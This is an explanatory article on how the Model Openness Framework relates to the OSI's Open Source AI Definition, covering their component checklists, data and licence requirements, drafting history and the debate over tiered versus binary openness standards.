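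The UN University has given the MOF its strongest endorsement from a public body. Its report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, funded by the Asian Development Bank, recommends the MOF as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. Digital public goods are open technologies that support the UN's development goals. The recommendation is untested in practice, since no AI system had received that recognition when the report came out in July 2026. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a guide for policymakers, includes a table of the MOF's components.

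The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) names the MOF as one of two recognised approaches to AI openness. It describes the MOF as treating openness as a spectrum, a reading that White and colleagues reject.

Evidence that companies use the MOF to choose models is harder to find. Searching for it can be confusing because the research firm Forrester offers its clients a separate "Model Openness Framework", also abbreviated to MOF, which rates models on 12 criteria and totals the scores.

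## How the framework relates to the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is the OSI's test of whether an AI system counts as open source. The OSI released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024, seven weeks before LF AI & Data issued the MOF specification. The OSI used the MOF's list of components while drafting the definition, but a model can meet either standard without meeting the other.

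### What the definition requires

The OSI's older definition, for software, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Nobody had a clear idea of what that form was for an AI system. The Open Source Initiative begins its answer with four freedoms. Anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. For machine learning, people can exercise these freedoms only if the developer provides:

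- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data
- the model's parameters

The information about data must describe all the training data, including its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The same rules apply to developers who release only weights, so most open-weight models don't meet the definition, whatever their licence.

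The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter about data than the definition. It says developers must share any training data that others may freely copy and redistribute, while the definition asks only for a list of it. It is also unclear how the definition treats data that a company could share but prefers to keep. The FAQ allows developers to withhold data "for explainable reasons", such as privacy, but the definition does not explain what makes data unshareable.

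### How the OSI used the MOF's component list

In February 2024 the OSI asked four groups of volunteers which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share an AI system. Each group looked at one system: BLOOM, Llama 2, the language model Pythia or the computer vision library OpenCV. The components came from a pre-release version of the MOF. According to the Open Source Initiative's account of the process, the votes produced these recommendations:

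| Recommendation | Components |
|---|---|
| Required | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; architecture; parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
| Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| Maybe required | Training and testing datasets; research paper; usage documentation |
| Likely not required | Model card; evaluation code; validation and benchmarking datasets; other data documentation |

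The OSI acknowledges that it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily. It wanted to see whether models like Llama 2 would qualify under a definition that did not require datasets. The four groups had 32 listed members, a small sample for a claim about what AI developers in general need. The members included two Meta employees in the Llama 2 group and Osborne, a co-author of the MOF paper, in the Pythia group.

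The OSI put the results into draft 0.0.6 on 10 March, eleven days before the MOF paper came out. A post on its forum, *Where to find the description of the "components"*, then directed readers to the paper for definitions of the terms.

The data requirements changed from draft to draft. In the Open Source Initiative's draft 0.0.7.1, the checklist was part of the definition and all datasets were optional, but developers had to describe their training data. By draft 0.0.9, the Initiative had moved the checklist to a separate page, which required at least one of four items: the datasets, a research paper, a technical report or a data card. The final checklist drops that minimum and refers readers to the definition.

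The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had hoped for a checklist that would work for any machine learning system. In the forum thread *Moving the Checklist to v1.0, MOF and Mozilla' Framework*, a participant involved in the drafting agreed with a critic that the MOF was too closely tied to the Linux Foundation's work on generative AI for that purpose. The OSI now describes the checklist as a learning tool and "not an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI".

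Trials of the drafts had also shown that such evaluations are hard. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems in 2024, but most could not finish because they could not find the necessary documentation. Among the systems with results, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI decided to keep reviewing licences but not to review individual systems. A forum post, *Why and how to certify Open Source AI*, suggested displaying OSAID compliance on the Model Openness Tool, where developers supply the links themselves.

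### Where the requirements differ

The OSI suggests treating its requirements as a threshold within the MOF's range of classes. The table shows why that threshold does not line up with the boundary between any two classes.

| Component | OSI checklist | Lowest MOF class that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and final parameters | Required | Class III |
| Training and inference code; supporting libraries and tools | Required | Class II |
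| Data preprocessing code | Required | Class I |
| Datasets | Can satisfy the data requirement, but other documents may do so instead | Class I |
| Research paper | Can help satisfy the data requirement | Class I |
| Technical report and data card | Can help satisfy the data requirement | Class III |
| Model card and evaluation results | Optional | Class III |
| Evaluation code and evaluation data | Optional | Class II |

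Lapwing, the hypothetical university model, is in Class II but fails the OSI checklist because the laboratory has not published its preprocessing code. It probably also fails on data, because the MOF requires only a summary of the training data, and a section in a model card is unlikely to contain enough detail for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

Suppose the laboratory publishes the preprocessing code and a full account of its data, but deletes the model card and the benchmark results. Lapwing could now pass the OSI checklist, but it would no longer qualify even for Class III. Someone who wants to rebuild or alter the model is better off with this second release. A company choosing a model for a product might prefer the original because it includes the benchmark results.

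A Class I model comes closest to satisfying both standards, because its developer has published the datasets and all the code. It could still fail the OSAID if its documentation does not explain where the data came from or how people labelled it.

Licences add another uncertainty. The OSAID requires "OSI-approved terms" for parameters and data information, while the MOF prefers CDLA-Permissive-2.0 for parameters and CC-BY-4.0 for documents. In the forum thread about the final checklist, one participant asked the OSI to clarify how it would treat such licences, and another agreed that it should review them. The OSI's *2025 annual report* mentions no decision. A developer who follows the MOF's advice exactly therefore cannot be sure of satisfying the OSAID. Licensing the parameters under Apache 2.0 would remove the doubt about them.

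### Withheld and unlicensed data

The two standards differ most over data that a developer cannot publish.

| Training data | Under the OSAID | For MOF Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | List it; the FAQ also says to share it | Provide it |
| Copyrighted web pages | List them and say where to find them | Provide them, or link to them and publish the preprocessing code; no licence needed |
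| A collection sold by a publisher | List it and say where to buy it | A purchase link is probably not enough |
| Hospital records | Describe them in detail | Class I is out of reach |

In practice, the framework and the Open Source AI Definition have nearly the same requirements for web pages. A developer can satisfy both with links, a thorough description and the code that turned the pages into training data, so dead links are a problem under both.

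A model trained on hospital records can be fully open source under the OSAID but cannot rise above Class II in the MOF, however well its developer describes the records. The MOF is stricter here about what developers must publish, but not about users' rights, since Class I accepts unlicensed datasets. The OSI checklist lists datasets as available under OSI-approved terms, so a developer with an unlicensed dataset would have to rely on the written description instead.

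### The Linux Foundation's own definitions

While the OSI was still drafting its definition, Ibrahim Haddad, a co-author of the MOF paper and then general manager of LF AI & Data, published two definitions of his own in a post for the organisation. He defines an "open source AI model" as one that includes the architecture, parameters and information about the training data, under licences that let anyone use, sell, change and redistribute them without restriction. An "open science AI model" adds everything people need to reproduce a similar model, including the training data, all the source code and the research. Haddad calls these definitions an extension of the MOF and expects models hosted by LF AI & Data to meet the open source one.

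Haddad's definition of "open source" is much easier to satisfy than the OSI's. It does not require training or preprocessing code, and it does not specify how detailed the information about data must be. It is even looser than Class III, which also requires a model card, evaluation results and a report. If a company published weights and architecture under Apache 2.0 with a page about its data, the model would be open source under Haddad's definition but not under the OSI's.

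Haddad's definition of "open science" resembles the MOF's Class I, which the MOF also calls "Open Science", but Haddad's requires a licence for the training data. A Class I model with unlicensed data would therefore not qualify. Haddad's definition is also stricter than the OSAID, which lets developers describe data they cannot share.

Haddad presents this work as narrower than the OSI's because it concerns models instead of whole systems. The two still conflict, because the OSAID applies the same requirements to models and weights as to whole systems.

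### Whether open source must include the training data

Many critics of the OSAID want it to require open training data. Barker (2024) attributes the lack of such a requirement to large language models, whose developers scrape the web because openly licensed text would supply only a fraction of what they need. Barker argues that redistributing a scraped dataset in full could never be fair use, so requiring open data would exclude these models.

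The OSI largely agrees with this account of the facts. It warns in its FAQ that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, and adds in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that such a rule would put open source at a disadvantage against proprietary systems. The disagreement is about whether a definition should adapt to common practice or exclude it.

Free software organisations have given less settled answers. The Free Software Foundation would call an application that depends on personal medical data nonfree, though using it could be "ethically excusable", as quoted in slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open source offices. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy is not yet sure whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training sets, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Bruce Perens, who wrote the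 original Open Source Definition, thinks AI needs no separate definition and would apply the old one, according to FOSS Force (2025).

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a strong legal argument. Its *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* considers a model trained on public web text whose owner has reserved all rights but has not opted out of AI training. Training on that text can be legal while republishing it is not. If the developer records which version of the text it used, when and how it retrieved it, and how it processed it, someone else can gather the same text without either of them infringing copyright. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also supports flexibility, arguing that large datasets inevitably contain some copyrighted material and that a model should not lose its open source status because someone finds it.

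The OSI's other argument, that training data is not like source code, is weaker. The OSI points out in its FAQ that programmers write software directly, while a model acquires its behaviour in training, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use the original data. But the same reasoning counts against requiring training code. The OSPO Alliance notes in its slides that some critics consider the OSAID too strict because developers have made thousands of versions of Llama without Meta's training or data processing code. The OSI replies that people need the training code to build their own versions because it is not standardised as software compilers are.

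Whether someone needs the training data to modify a model depends on what "modify" means. Fine-tuning usually requires only the weights, but retraining without a particular group of documents requires the data or a very good substitute. The OSAID assumes that a detailed description of the data can be that substitute, but the FAQ gives no example of anyone rebuilding a model from one. According to a reply in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, the drafters deliberately left the wording vague so that it would survive changes in technology, while still intending to make retraining possible.

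Open datasets have also become more common since the OSI made its case. In its 2025 report, the OSI names EleutherAI's Common Pile as an example and credits the OLMo project with developing models entirely on open datasets. This growth weakens the claim that a strict rule would leave only a tiny niche, although it doesn't help medical AI.

### One test or several levels

A post in the same forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, says that the OSAID "must be binary, just like the Open Source Definition for software". Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, made the same argument at a Linux Foundation conference in 2025, comparing open source to a gate that a system either passes or does not. OpenForum Europe, a think tank, agrees and warns that blurring the definition would disrupt innovation. Lawmakers have a practical reason to want a single test,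 because the EU AI Act exempts open source AI from some duties and regulators have to decide which models qualify.

In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Tarkowski and Keller of the think tank Open Future consider the OSI's choice on data pragmatic, but argue that a tiered standard like the MOF would have settled the dispute most easily by reserving the top tier for models with shared data. They favour tiers, but would also accept a single test with another name, keeping "open source" for models with openly licensed data. They see training datasets as the closest thing an AI model has to source code.

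The MOF's classes measure only completeness, so it is not quite the alternative to the Open Source AI Definition that this debate makes it out to be. A regulator who adopted the MOF would also still face the hardest decision, which is what class a model must reach to earn an exemption. Setting the threshold at Class III would exempt models whose training nobody outside the developer can examine, while setting it at Class I would exclude models built on private medical data.

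Another forum participant objects to giving licences so much weight, arguing in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that a company can gain credit for openness by putting Apache 2.0 on its weights without disclosing its data or code. This criticism applies more to the MOF than to the OSAID. With the right documents, such a model could reach Class III and count as open under the MOF, whereas the OSI's volunteers failed Mixtral, one of the critic's examples.

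Mozilla has supported both approaches. In ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024), Ayah Bdeir, who led Mozilla's AI strategy, praised the OSAID's data rule for going further than many supposedly open models do. Months earlier, Mozilla and Columbia University had gathered more than 40 researchers and practitioners to discuss openness in AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) built on that discussion to present a way of describing systems that covers their data, code, weights, documentation, licences, infrastructure and safeguards, but does not assign a class or set a pass mark. Maffulli was a co-author, and the OSI considered adapting its checklist to the framework.

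The successor appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published that August, explains that the new version treats openness as a gradient and deliberately does not prescribe how open every system should be. It also says that safety assessments should consider how a model is deployed and what safeguards surround it, as well as the model itself. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* lists the OSI among the collaborators. The OSI can take part without giving up its single test, because describing how much a developer has released is a different task from deciding who may use the term "open source".

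### Whether either side has changed its position

The OSI has not revised the OSAID, but it is considering doing so. In its 2025 annual report, it promised to "advance" the definition in 2026. In July, its new executive director, O'Brien (2026), announced a fellowship that would lead its AI work in *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report*. According to the OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship*, the two-year programme includes workshops on possible updates or revisions. In November, the OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future. The site menu on the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026) page, from 1 December, still listed version 1.0.

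A revision may take a while. The OSI's revenue fell from about $1.09 million in 2024 to $667,000 in 2025, and it spent only about $58,000 of its 2025 programme budget on AI.

The Commons does not appear to have changed its requirements since issuing Specification 1.0, so the mismatch between the two standards remains.
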